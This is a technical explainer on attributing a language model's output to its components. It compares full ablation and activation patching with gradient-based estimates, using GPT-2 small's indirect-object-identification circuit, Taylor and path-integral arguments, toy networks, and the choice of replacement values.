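# Full ablation and small perturbation as ways to attribute a model's output to its components

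## Components, interventions and the main example

Attribution, in the study of neural networks, means working out how much each part of a network contributed to an output. It is a basic and usually early step in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute their answers, because explaining how a language model finished a sentence requires knowing which of its thousands of parts contributed. Researchers mostly find this out by changing the output of one part, running the rest of the model, and measuring how much the answer changes. The change can remove the part's original contribution entirely, or it can be so small that researchers can use calculus to find its effect.

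### How a transformer builds up its output

Many of the experiments in this area use GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has only about 117 million parameters, but it is a transformer, the same basic design as its much larger successors. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

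Between the input and the logits, the model keeps one vector of 768 numbers for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its place in the text, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer also takes its input from the stream, so in the field's jargon layers "read" from the stream and "write" to it.

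GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and each does two things in turn. First, 12 attention heads working side by side move information from earlier token positions to later ones. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of 3,072 simple units or neurons, processes each position separately. If xᵢ is the stream as it enters layer i, hᵢⱼ the output of head j in that layer, and mᵢ the output of the MLP, the update is

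x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ)

xᵢ₊₁ = x′ᵢ + mᵢ(x′ᵢ)

To produce its output at a position, an attention head computes a query at that position, and a key and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The attention weights depend on how well the query matches each key, and they add up to one. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, then multiplies the result by a matrix to get its output. Changing the query therefore changes how much weight each position gets, while changing the values changes the vectors being averaged.

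After layer 11, the stream at the last position is the sum of 157 vectors: the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. A layer norm rescales this sum, and the unembedding matrix converts it into logits. Apart from that rescaling, each vector contributes separately and directly to every logit, and simple arithmetic is enough to calculate each contribution.

This arithmetic leaves out indirect effects. Head 6 of layer 9 contributes directly to the logits, but its output is also part of the input to the layer 9 MLP and to everything in layers 10 and 11, whose outputs can change in response. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) builds a test on the fact that this influence runs only forwards. A change to two heads in layer 9 can affect the heads of layers 10 and 11, but not earlier heads or the other heads of layer 9, which read the stream before any head in their layer has written to it.

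A component is any part of the network whose output an experimenter can change separately, and its activation is the value it outputs on a given input. A component can be a whole MLP layer, an attention head or a single neuron, and the experimenter can change its activation at every token position or only at one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, so choosing neurons gives many more components.

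### One sentence and its corrupted version

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how GPT-2 small completes sentences like this one:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right next word is "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, using names from a list of 100 English first names. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes IOI as one of the most studied tasks in the field, in part because even small models do it well.

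Measuring the effect of a change requires a metric, a single number that represents the behaviour. For IOI it is usually the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the indirect object had a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

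The logit difference is useful because it doesn't change when a component merely raises the logits of both names by the same amount, for example because the grammar calls for a name. But it leaves out every other word in the vocabulary. The model gives the indirect object an average probability of only 49%. When Mueller and colleagues had the model produce its top choice on their own sentences, it was right 92% of the time.

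The model also has a constant bias toward "John", which is a more common word than "Mary". Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that this bias raises the "John" logit by about 1 relative to "Mary", compared with a total logit difference of about 3. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the two names swapped removes the bias.

Most experiments compare two runs of the model. The clean prompt is the sentence above, on which the behaviour occurs. The corrupted prompt is a close variant with a different answer:

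> When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to

Now the right answer is "John", and the metric, still "Mary" minus "John", should be negative. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) makes its corrupted prompts this way, replacing the second mention of the subject with the indirect object's name. The two prompts share their language, their grammar and the need for a name at the end, so comparing them picks out the components that carry information about who is giving the drink to whom. The prompts are identical before the changed word, so their activations there are identical too, and exchanging them has no effect.

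Wang and colleagues corrupted the prompt more drastically, using three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the sentence no longer has a single plausible answer.

### Replacing an activation

Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that no longer carries its information. The crudest choice is zero. Another is the component's average activation over a set of reference prompts, which removes information that varies between the prompts and keeps what they have in common. For example, if a head's output encodes both that a name comes next and which name it is, averaging over many names keeps only the information that a name comes next.

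Activation patching takes the replacement from a particular run instead. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the other prompt, replacing the chosen component's activation with the stored one and letting the model compute everything downstream as usual. The resulting change in the metric measures the effect of the replacement. The experimenter repeats this for each component on the list.

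*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the choice of second prompt controls which information a patch changes. Suppose the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The activations also encode that the text is English and that it states a fact about a location, and an ablation can do damage by destroying any of this information. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language.

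Mueller and colleagues count zeroing and averaging as forms of activation patching, while others reserve the term for copying activations from another prompt. The narrower definition is useful because it distinguishes patching from ablation.

Both interventions measure a component's total effect, which includes the responses of later components. To measure one head's direct effect on a chosen target, Wang and colleagues devised path patching. They give the head its activation from the corrupted prompt and freeze all other heads at their original activations, so the change can travel only along the residual stream and through MLPs. They record the input the target would receive, then feed it to the target in a final run and measure the logit difference.

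### The heads behind the answer

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the IOI behaviour backwards. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect the queries of those heads, and so on towards the input. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. A circuit is a subset of the model's components that carries out the task. Head 6 of layer 9 is written 9.6, with heads also numbered from zero.

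| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use that record to attend to "went", and so give the same signal by another route |
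| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Contribute little normally, but take over name moving when the name movers are gone |

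The "S" in S-inhibition stands for subject. These heads act through the queries of the name movers. They are a good example of an indirect effect because they matter mainly through later heads that read their output. The roles of heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 are less certain than they look in the table. Wang and colleagues called them "fuzzy" members of their groups because they also attend to other tokens.

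The same researchers could only speculate that some heads push against the right answer because hedging helps the model avoid large losses when it is wrong.

The heads closest to the output are the easiest to rediscover. *MURANO* (2026) presents a software framework for such experiments and includes a new sweep over the heads of GPT-2 small. Replacing the outputs of the three name movers lowered the logit difference most, and replacing those of the two negative name movers raised it most.

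IOI is still used as a test case in 2026, long after GPT-2 small stopped being interesting for its abilities, because few language model behaviours have a list of parts this detailed. *ObserverBench* (2026) treats the name movers, backups and negative name movers as known groups and tests how well different methods predict the effect of removing them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses IOI because other people had assigned the heads their roles before the work began.

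### The metric as a function of one activation

The same notation covers all these interventions. Let a be a component's activation on a fixed prompt, and let F(a) be the metric as a function of this activation alone, with everything before the component left unchanged and everything after it recomputed. Overwriting the activation with another value a′ gives F(a′). *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) sets up the problem in the same way.

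The removal effect is then

F(a′) − F(a),

where a′ is zero, an average, or the activation from the other prompt. In the clean IOI run, a negative removal effect means that the component had been helping "Mary" and a positive one that it had been working against her. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, average this difference over many pairs of prompts and then drop the sign, so a head that does harm can rank as high as one that helps.

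The gradient of F at a, written ∇F(a), is the list of slopes of the metric, one for each number in the activation. For the output of one head at one position, that is 768 slopes. They express the component's sensitivity, or how fast the metric starts to change as the activation moves away from its present value. For a small step of size ε in a direction d,

F(a + εd) − F(a) ≈ ε ∇F(a) · d,

and the approximation gets better as ε shrinks. Training a network uses gradients too, but with respect to the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the activation is what moves, a difference that Nanda takes care to point out.

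If F were linear between a and a′, its slope at a multiplied by the distance between them would equal the removal effect. In a transformer, F is generally curved because the softmaxes, neurons and layer norms that follow the component are nonlinear. Full replacement compares the metric at two points that may be far apart, while the gradient describes only how the metric changes near one of them. Different components can therefore appear important for the same output, depending on which method is used.

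## Deciding what to ask: the effect of removal or of a small change

An analyst first has to decide what they want to know about a component: how much it contributed to the output, or how the output would respond if its activation moved a little. The answers can differ even in a model simple enough to work out by hand. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a person with two investments, x₁ and x₂, whose capital in ten years will be

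C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂.

An extra dollar in the first investment adds 1.05 dollars to the final capital, and an extra dollar in the second adds 10. If 100,000 dollars are in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for only 10,000. We can use the slopes, 1.05 and 10, to decide where to put the next dollar, but to find how much of the final capital came from each investment, we have to multiply its slope by the amount invested.

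A gradient can measure the effect of a small change or estimate the effect of removal. On its own, it describes how sensitive the output is at the present activation. A removal experiment can't refute this measurement, because it isn't a prediction about removal. An analyst can also multiply the gradient by the full change in activation to get the gradient estimate, a prediction of the removal effect that takes little compute. This prediction can be wrong, and it is exact for the investments only because the formula is linear.

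Ancona and colleagues call attribution local if it measures the effect of a small change and global if it measures the effect of removal. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) makes the same distinction and recommends comparing the two kinds separately. A method may measure slopes well and still do badly on a removal test.

### Which question suits which purpose

Pruning makes a network smaller by deleting parts of it, so the relevant quantity is the effect of removal. Deleting each candidate in turn and rerunning the model takes a lot of compute, so many pruning methods use gradients instead. For example, *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) shrinks models that turn camera images and text into driving actions. It attaches a gate α to each attention head and MLP channel, where α = 0 removes the unit. To first order, closing the gate changes the loss by −∂L/∂α,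 and the method removes the units with the smallest estimated effect first. This gradient estimate is useful only if it predicts the effect of deletion.

Other pruning scores skip the multiplication and rank parts by the size of the gradient alone. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested such a score on small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each transformer had 20 components (16 heads and 4 MLPs). Ye ranked the components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to each one's weights, and then by how much accuracy fell when each one's average output replaced its real output. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 on reversal but only 0.27 on sorting, and in one training run it was −0.18.

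The experiment shows that sensitivity to weights was a poor substitute for a removal effect in the sorting models. Ye takes this as a failure of gradient-based attribution in general, but that conclusion is too strong because the score leaves out the change ablation makes to the activation. The experiment does not show how well a proper gradient estimate would have done.

Pruning also rarely removes only one part. *CoCurve* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a joint removal problem, because the effects of two deletions can reinforce or partly cancel each other. Even an accurate list of single removal effects therefore doesn't show which set of parts a model can do without.

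Sensitivity is the right measure for predicting the effect of a fine adjustment. Quantization, for instance, stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, and the rounding shifts each one slightly. A component may tolerate this rounding well even if removing it would be disastrous. *SNIP* (2026) models the rounding error as a small random perturbation and uses the length of the gradient to estimate the damage. The length matters because the error has no preferred direction. If every number in an activation gets an independent error with standard deviation s, the metric moves by about s times the length of the gradient.

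Many small changes can add up to a large one. *ScaleBITS* (2026) points out that a heavily quantized model can differ so much from the original that slopes measured on the original no longer reflect the effect of further changes. It therefore measures the slopes on the quantized model.

Steering raises a similar difficulty. It changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream, and the user chooses the vector's strength. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses slopes to reason about what else weak steering will disturb, but only to motivate predictors that it then tests by experiment. That caution seems right, because the useful strengths may lie outside the range where the slope is a good guide. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), steering too weakly fails to change behaviour meaningfully, and steering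 too strongly degrades performance.

Explaining one answer usually requires measuring the effect of removal against a stated alternative. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argues that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. An attribution therefore needs a baseline to represent the cause's absence. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) suggests choosing the baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For the IOI sentence, a natural baseline is the corrupted prompt, in which Mary gives the drink to John.

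Some questions about a single answer do concern small changes. For example, someone looking for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier mislabel it wants to know the slopes at that image. Ancona and colleagues name this as a practical use of local attribution.

Neither measurement necessarily shows where to intervene for another purpose. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined causal tracing, which restores stored activations in a corrupted run to find where a model holds a fact. For individual facts, the tracing results were unrelated to how well editing the model at those places worked, so someone who wants to edit a fact should test edits directly.

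### How the gradient estimate relates to the removal effect

Write the replacement activation as a′ = a + d, so that d is the full change (−a for zero ablation). If F is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

F(a + d) − F(a) = ∇F(a) · d + ½ dᵀHd + higher terms.

The left-hand side is the removal effect, and the first term on the right is the gradient estimate. H is the matrix of second derivatives of F at a. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which F's slope with respect to the activation's i-th number changes as the j-th number changes. The product dᵀHd measures how much F curves in the direction of the replacement.

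The gap between the two measurements is therefore ½ dᵀHd plus the higher-order terms. Zhang and Wang show that the sum of the higher-order terms is at most L‖d‖³/6, where ‖d‖ is the length of d and L bounds how fast H can change along the path of the change. Halving d halves the gradient estimate, but it divides the quadratic term by four and the bound on the higher-order terms by eight.

A second formula relates the two without leaving any terms over. Move the activation in a straight line from a to a + d, and let g(t) = F(a + td) be the metric on the way, with t running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the slope of g is

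g′(t) = ∇F(a + td) · d.

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that the total change in g is the integral of its slope, so

F(a + d) − F(a) = [∫₀¹ ∇F(a + td) dt] · d.

The integral in brackets is the average gradient along the path. The removal effect is this average gradient times d, while the gradient estimate is the starting gradient times d. The two are equal exactly when the average slope in the direction of d equals the starting slope in that direction. This can happen by chance for a curved function, if stretches steeper than the start offset flatter ones.

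Subtracting the starting slope from the average also shows where the ½ in Taylor's formula comes from. The gap is

∫₀¹ (1 − t) dᵀH(a + td)d dt,

where H(a + td) is the matrix of second derivatives at that point on the path. If the curvature is the same all the way along, the integral of 1 − t is ½ and the gap is exactly ½ dᵀHd. Otherwise, curvature near the start counts for more than curvature near the end, because it affects the slope over more of the remaining path.

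Ancona and colleagues state the path-average identity for setting one input to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues base their integrated gradients method on it. The method moves all the inputs together from a baseline to their actual values and gives each input its share of the change in the output. Unlike the Taylor expansion, the identity holds for continuous functions with kinks, such as the ReLU function max(0, x) used in many networks.

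In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested this numerically on Pythia-70m, a small six-layer language model, by replacing each layer's output with its average and measuring the change in the loss. Predictions from the starting slope had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured changes and were 10 to 100 times too small. Averaging the slope over 32 points on the path raised the correlation to 0.98. In five small transformers trained on sequences of brackets, the starting slope gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59, while the average slope always gave more than 0.9995. McCann notes that the high correlations follow from the identity and only confirm that 32 points are enough to approximate the integral. The main finding is therefore the low correlations for the starting slope, although six layers are few for estimating a correlation.

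McCann attributes the failure to the models being fully trained. For zero ablation, the corresponding small change is to shrink a head's output slightly, and shrinking it by 1% on every text has the same effect as shrinking the head's output matrix by 1%. Training ends near a point where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the average loss, so the average slope in this direction is close to zero even if removing the head would greatly increase the loss. *RTAQ* (2026) describes a similar argument in quantization, where methods drop the first-order term around a trained model and measure sensitivity with the quadratic term. The argument applies to the training loss averaged over many texts. Slopes on a single text can still be large, and so can the slopes of a logit difference, which training doesn't minimise directly.

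With some metrics, the gradient estimate is zero for every component, whatever its role. Gong and colleagues measure pruning damage by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the pruned model's next-token probabilities from the original's. This divergence is zero for the intact model and can never be negative, so the intact model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Gong and colleagues therefore start from the quadratic term, which they estimate by removing each unit once and recording how the logits change.

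A fair comparison also needs the same d on both sides. *FlyHack* (2026) tests attribution on a vision model whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections between real neurons. It treats replacing an activation with zero, with an average and with an activation from another input as distinct causal questions. Gradient-based scores ranked the important connections highly whichever replacement they assumed, but the sizes of the scores were only meaningful for that replacement. An analyst who computes a gradient estimate for zero ablation and checks it by patching in an activation from another input may blame the gradient for a disagreement caused by the different replacement.

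In practice, gradient estimates can be too small or too large. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found that head 4.11 had the seventh-largest effect on IOI by activation patching but ranked only 27th by gradient estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that gradient estimates for connections between components tended to be too large. The best-fitting line suggested that they were about twice the measured effects, though the fit was weak (R² = 0.27). For one outlying connection, the paper traced the metric along the whole path and found that it changed steeply at first and then flattened.

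### Four small networks

Four functions of one or two activations show the main ways in which the measurements agree, disagree or both mislead. Every activation starts at 1 and removal sets it to 0, so d = −1 for each. Each removal either lowers the output or leaves it unchanged, and the figures below give the size of the drop.

**Saturation.** Let

F(a) = sigmoid(10a − 5), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

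The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends. It turns the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" into the probability of "Mary" when those are the only two options. One can therefore think of a as the activation of a name mover and 10a − 5 as the logit difference.

The output is 0.993 at a = 1 and 0.007 at a = 0, so removal lowers it by 0.987. The slope at a = 1 is only 0.066, so the gradient estimate is about 15 times too small. Adding the quadratic term raises the estimate to 0.394, which is still only 40% of the actual drop. Most of the drop happens around a = 0.5, where the slope is 2.5, and the first two derivatives at a = 1 give too little information about that part of the curve. Averaging the slopes at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gives 0.991, very close to the actual drop.

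The error depends on the starting point and the metric. On a prompt where a is 0.5, removal lowers the probability by 0.493, but the gradient estimate is 1.25, which now makes the component look more important than it is. If the analyst measures the logit difference instead of the probability, the function is 10a − 5, and both methods give a loss of 10 when a is 1.

Changing the metric doesn't help when the saturation is inside the model. Kramár and colleagues note that if only one key changes, the attention weight on its position is a sigmoid of the match between key and query. A head that already gives nearly all its attention to "Mary" is on the flat part of that curve. In Pythia-12B, many of the components that the gradient estimate wrongly ranked low were keys and queries whose replacement greatly changed the attention weights. The slope can even be exactly zero, as it is at x = 2 for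 the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which Sundararajan and colleagues use as an example and which still falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 2 to 0.

**Late backup.** Let

F(a) = a + max(0, 0.8 − a).

The second term stands for another component that contributes nothing while a is above 0.8 and makes up the shortfall once a drops below it. At a = 1 the slope is 1, so the gradient estimate is that removal would lower the output by 1, the entire output. But full removal leaves an output of 0.8, a drop of only 0.2. As a falls from 1 to 0, the slope is 1 for the first fifth of the way and 0 for the rest, which averages to 0.2.

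The curve is straight around a = 1, so the quadratic term is zero and no measurement near that point can reveal the backup. Lowering a by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1, which matches the slope. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are a natural comparison, though real backup is less tidy. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The small change shows that the component supplies the whole output at the start, and removal shows that the network can replace most of what it supplies.

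However, an overestimate alone isn't evidence of backup. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit that computes max(0, x − 10). At x = 11 its output is 1 and its slope is 1, so the gradient estimate for removing x is 11, but removing x lowers the output by only 1. The threshold causes this overestimate, and no second component is involved.

**Either suffices.** Let

F(a₁, a₂) = min(1, a₁ + a₂).

At (1, 1) the sum is 2, above the limit of 1, so a small change to either activation doesn't affect the output. Removing just one also leaves the output unchanged, because the other keeps the sum at 1. Both measurements are therefore zero for each activation, even though removing the two together takes the output from 1 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues use an equivalent network to show that removal and gradients can both miss inputs that the output depends on.

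Here the gradient estimate correctly predicts that removing either part alone has zero effect. The two methods match perfectly, so comparing them would not reveal that anything is missing. That shows up only if we remove both parts together, or remove one and then measure the other again. Once a₁ is gone, removing a₂ lowers the output by the full 1, so whichever part is removed second looks essential.

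Ye's sorting models show a less clear-cut version of this pattern. Among components with large gradients and little effect on their own, removing one lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them all together lowered it by 43.8. In one training run, the single removals slightly improved accuracy on average, but the joint removal reduced it from 73% to zero. Ye describes the overall excess as fourteenfold, dividing the joint drop by the average drop for one component. Dividing by the sum of the single drops would be fairer and would give a smaller ratio.

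**Both needed.** Let

F(a₁, a₂) = a₁ × a₂.

Removing either part brings the output from 1 to 0, a loss of 1. The slope for each part at (1, 1) is also 1, and since the function is linear in each activation separately, the gradient estimates each of these losses exactly. But the two losses add up to 2, while removing both parts lowers the output by only 1, because removing the second changes nothing once the first is gone.

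Heimersheim and Nanda describe circuits of these last two kinds as OR gates and AND gates. In both, the separate effects leave out the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. The interaction adds 1 to the loss in the OR network and subtracts 1 in the AND network. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) gives the general form, in which the effect of removing a group is the sum of the first-order terms, each member's own higher-order terms, and the terms that involve several members at once.

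The Taylor formula shows this exactly for a₁ × a₂. H has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so with d = (−1, −1) the quadratic term ½ dᵀHd is +1. The gradient estimate for joint removal is −2, and adding 1 gives the correct change of −1. For min(1, a₁ + a₂), every second derivative at (1, 1) is zero because the function bends further along the path. A quadratic correction at the starting point is therefore zero and misses the interaction.

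Averaging slopes along the joint path gets the total right for both networks, but it gives two redundant components the same scores as two indispensable ones. As both activations move from 1 to 0 together, each slope in the OR network is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second. In the AND network, each slope falls steadily from 1 to 0. Each slope therefore averages 0.5 in both networks.

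No other way of assigning one score per part solves this in general. Two parts have three removal effects (the first alone, the second alone and both together), and two scores can match all three only if the effect of removing both equals the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Ancona and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the five methods they compare, including integrated gradients and removing one input at a time. With these methods, the summed scores match the effect of removing every group of inputs only when the model behaves linearly.

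| Pattern | Gradient estimate of loss | Loss on removal | Loss on joint removal | Wrong conclusion from one measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation: sigmoid(10a − 5) | 0.066 | 0.987 | n/a | Gradient: the component hardly matters. Removal: even small changes to it must be harmful |
| Late backup: a + max(0, 0.8 − a) | 1 | 0.2 | n/a | Gradient: the output would vanish without the component. Removal: the component supplies little of the present output |
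| Either suffices: min(1, a₁ + a₂) | 0 for each part | 0 for each part | 1 | Either measure: neither part matters, so both can go |
| Both needed: a₁ × a₂ | 1 for each part | 1 for each part | 1 | Either measure: the parts make separate contributions, worth 2 in total |

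## Removing a component: choosing what replaces its activation

In the four small networks, removing a component meant setting its activation to zero. A language model has no such obvious replacement, because its later layers compute something from whatever value they receive, and the removal effect depends heavily on that value. Li and Janson (2024, *Optimal ablation for interpretability*) tried several replacements on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small in the IOI task. For the median component, setting the activation to zero did about nine times as much damage as using the best constant they could find.

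They explain such differences by splitting the damage into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by false or contradictory information the replacement introduces. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs with different labels and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. If that information disappears, the classifier can do no better than give each label 50%, for a logarithmic loss of 0.69. If the component takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label 100% and the loss is infinite.

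Suppose that a name mover's output at the final "to" encodes both that a name comes next and that the name is "Mary".

| Replacement | Deletes | Keeps | Can inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Both facts | Nothing | A value the head never outputs |
| Average over IOI prompts | "Mary" | That a name comes next | A blend of names that no prompt produces |
| Activation from a random IOI prompt | "Mary" | That a name comes next | Another name, such as "Alice" |
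| Activation from the matched prompt | "Mary" | Everything the two prompts share | "John", the wrong answer |
| Original activation plus noise | Part of both facts | The rest | A random vector |
| Constant that minimises loss | "Mary" | Whatever helps on all the prompts | A useful signal the head never supplied |

### Zero, averages and random draws

Zero ablation is the easiest to run because it needs no other prompts. It also deletes the most, including information that is the same on every prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how this affects results, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries the positions of the tokens to an attention head. Positions don't vary between prompts, so replacing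 the connection's activation with one from another prompt leaves this information intact, and the connection looks unnecessary. Zeroing the activation destroys the information, which makes the connection look essential. Both results are right, and the analyst has to decide whether keeping track of positions is part of the task.

Zero is not a neutral replacement value in most networks. A component may add much the same large vector on every prompt, which later layers use like a fixed offset, and setting the activation to zero removes that offset. Zero would be neutral if the network had been trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. But Li and Janson point out that retraining a model with dropout changes the model and encourages redundancy among its components.

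When the replacement is an average, the choice of reference prompts matters. An average over IOI sentences would still signal that a name comes next, which an average over ordinary web text mostly wouldn't. If the average is taken separately at each position and only one prompt is long enough to reach a certain position, the average there is that prompt's own activation, so substituting it removes nothing. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling the later positions.

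An activation's average is the best constant to replace it with if the output is linear in the activation, the coefficients don't depend on the activation, and the loss is squared distance. Otherwise it can be a poor choice. For example, suppose an activation is +1 and −1 equally often, and a later layer responds only to its absolute value. That value is always 1, but replacing the activation with its average changes it to 0.

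Resampling avoids that problem by using an activation that the component produced on another prompt, but this activation carries information specific to that prompt. For example, a name mover's output from a sentence about Alice raises the logit of "Alice" and may conflict with the information other heads have extracted from the current sentence. The measured effect also varies with the prompt drawn, so analysts average it over many draws.

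### Matched prompts and noise

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations because a matched prompt limits what a patch changes. They also advise trying a range of corrupted prompts.

The corrupted prompt injects a signal deliberately here, which affects the size of the result. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and subtracts 2 on the corrupted one. If the rest of the model is linear, patching changes the metric by 4. Half of that change comes from losing the head's support for "Mary", and half from adding support for "John". Using three unrelated names, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids the push towards "John" but brings in names that aren't in the sentence.

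The choice of second prompt also determines which components patching detects. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the subject, patching one head at a time detected at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the opening clause, almost every variant of the method detected all three. Mueller and colleagues similarly note that replacing a name with a random one changes the task to choosing the right name over a random name.

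Li and Janson raise two further objections. Someone has to design the pairs, and some behaviours may have no suitable pair. The replacement also depends on the original prompt, so it can still carry useful information about that prompt. They call this partial ablation, in contrast to total ablation, where the replacement is independent of the prompt.

Adding noise avoids the need to design a second prompt. Causal tracing usually adds noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings to the embeddings of the important words, then restores the original activation of one component at a time. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a related word. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps.

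Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise, besides hiding the fact, was disrupting the model, and they looked for signs of this in the name mover heads. On clean IOI prompts, these heads give an average of 58% of their attention to the indirect object. Swapping the names preserves this pattern, with the two roles exchanged. Under noise, the heads give 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only about half of the lost logit difference under noise, but all of it after a swap. They call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. Every head that either method detected belonged to the known circuit.

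### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, is to search for the best constant. Let g(a) be the model's average loss over the task's prompts when the component outputs a on all of them. They measure this loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions. The optimal constant is

a* = arg minₐ g(a).

No total ablation does less damage than replacing the activation with a*. Any replacement chosen without regard to the prompt is a draw from some distribution over values of a, so its expected loss is an average of g(a) over that distribution. An average can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*). This argument covers zero, the average and random draws, but not matched prompts. There is no formula for a* in a transformer, so Li and Janson start from the average activation and improve it by gradient descent.

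They compared the methods on all 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small. Their matched prompts used random, distinct names.

| Replacement | Mean damage per component | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Random draw | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Average | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation comes closest to the ranking from matched prompts, and it doesn't require anyone to design such prompts. For the median component, it does about 89% as much damage as a matched prompt. The large gap between the means must therefore come from a minority of components for which the matched prompt does far more damage.

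Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from the other total ablations to spoofing, because the optimal constant carries no more information about the individual prompt than the other replacements do. This is a good argument against interpreting the damage from zero ablation as lost information, but it doesn't show that the optimal constant only removes something. An optimised constant can supply a signal that helps on every prompt in the task, or activate machinery that the intact model doesn't use. Li and Janson acknowledge the second possibility but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because dormant duplicates would waste the model's capacity. The backup name movers are a reason to be less confident, since a search for the least harmful constant might find one that activates them.

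### Damage from states no input produces

Spoofing is one example of a broader objection to removal experiments. Training fits the later layers only to activations that real inputs produce. A replacement can create a combination of activations that no input produces, and the later layers may then respond in ways that reveal little about how they normally function. Part of the drop in performance would then be an artefact of the experiment.

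Even a replacement taken from real activations can put a layer in a state it doesn't naturally reach. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a two-dimensional disc of radius r centred at the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from its centre. They prove that exhaustively patching single coordinates produces points outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

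They also work through a small network in which this changes the explanation. An activation of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, feeds three units:

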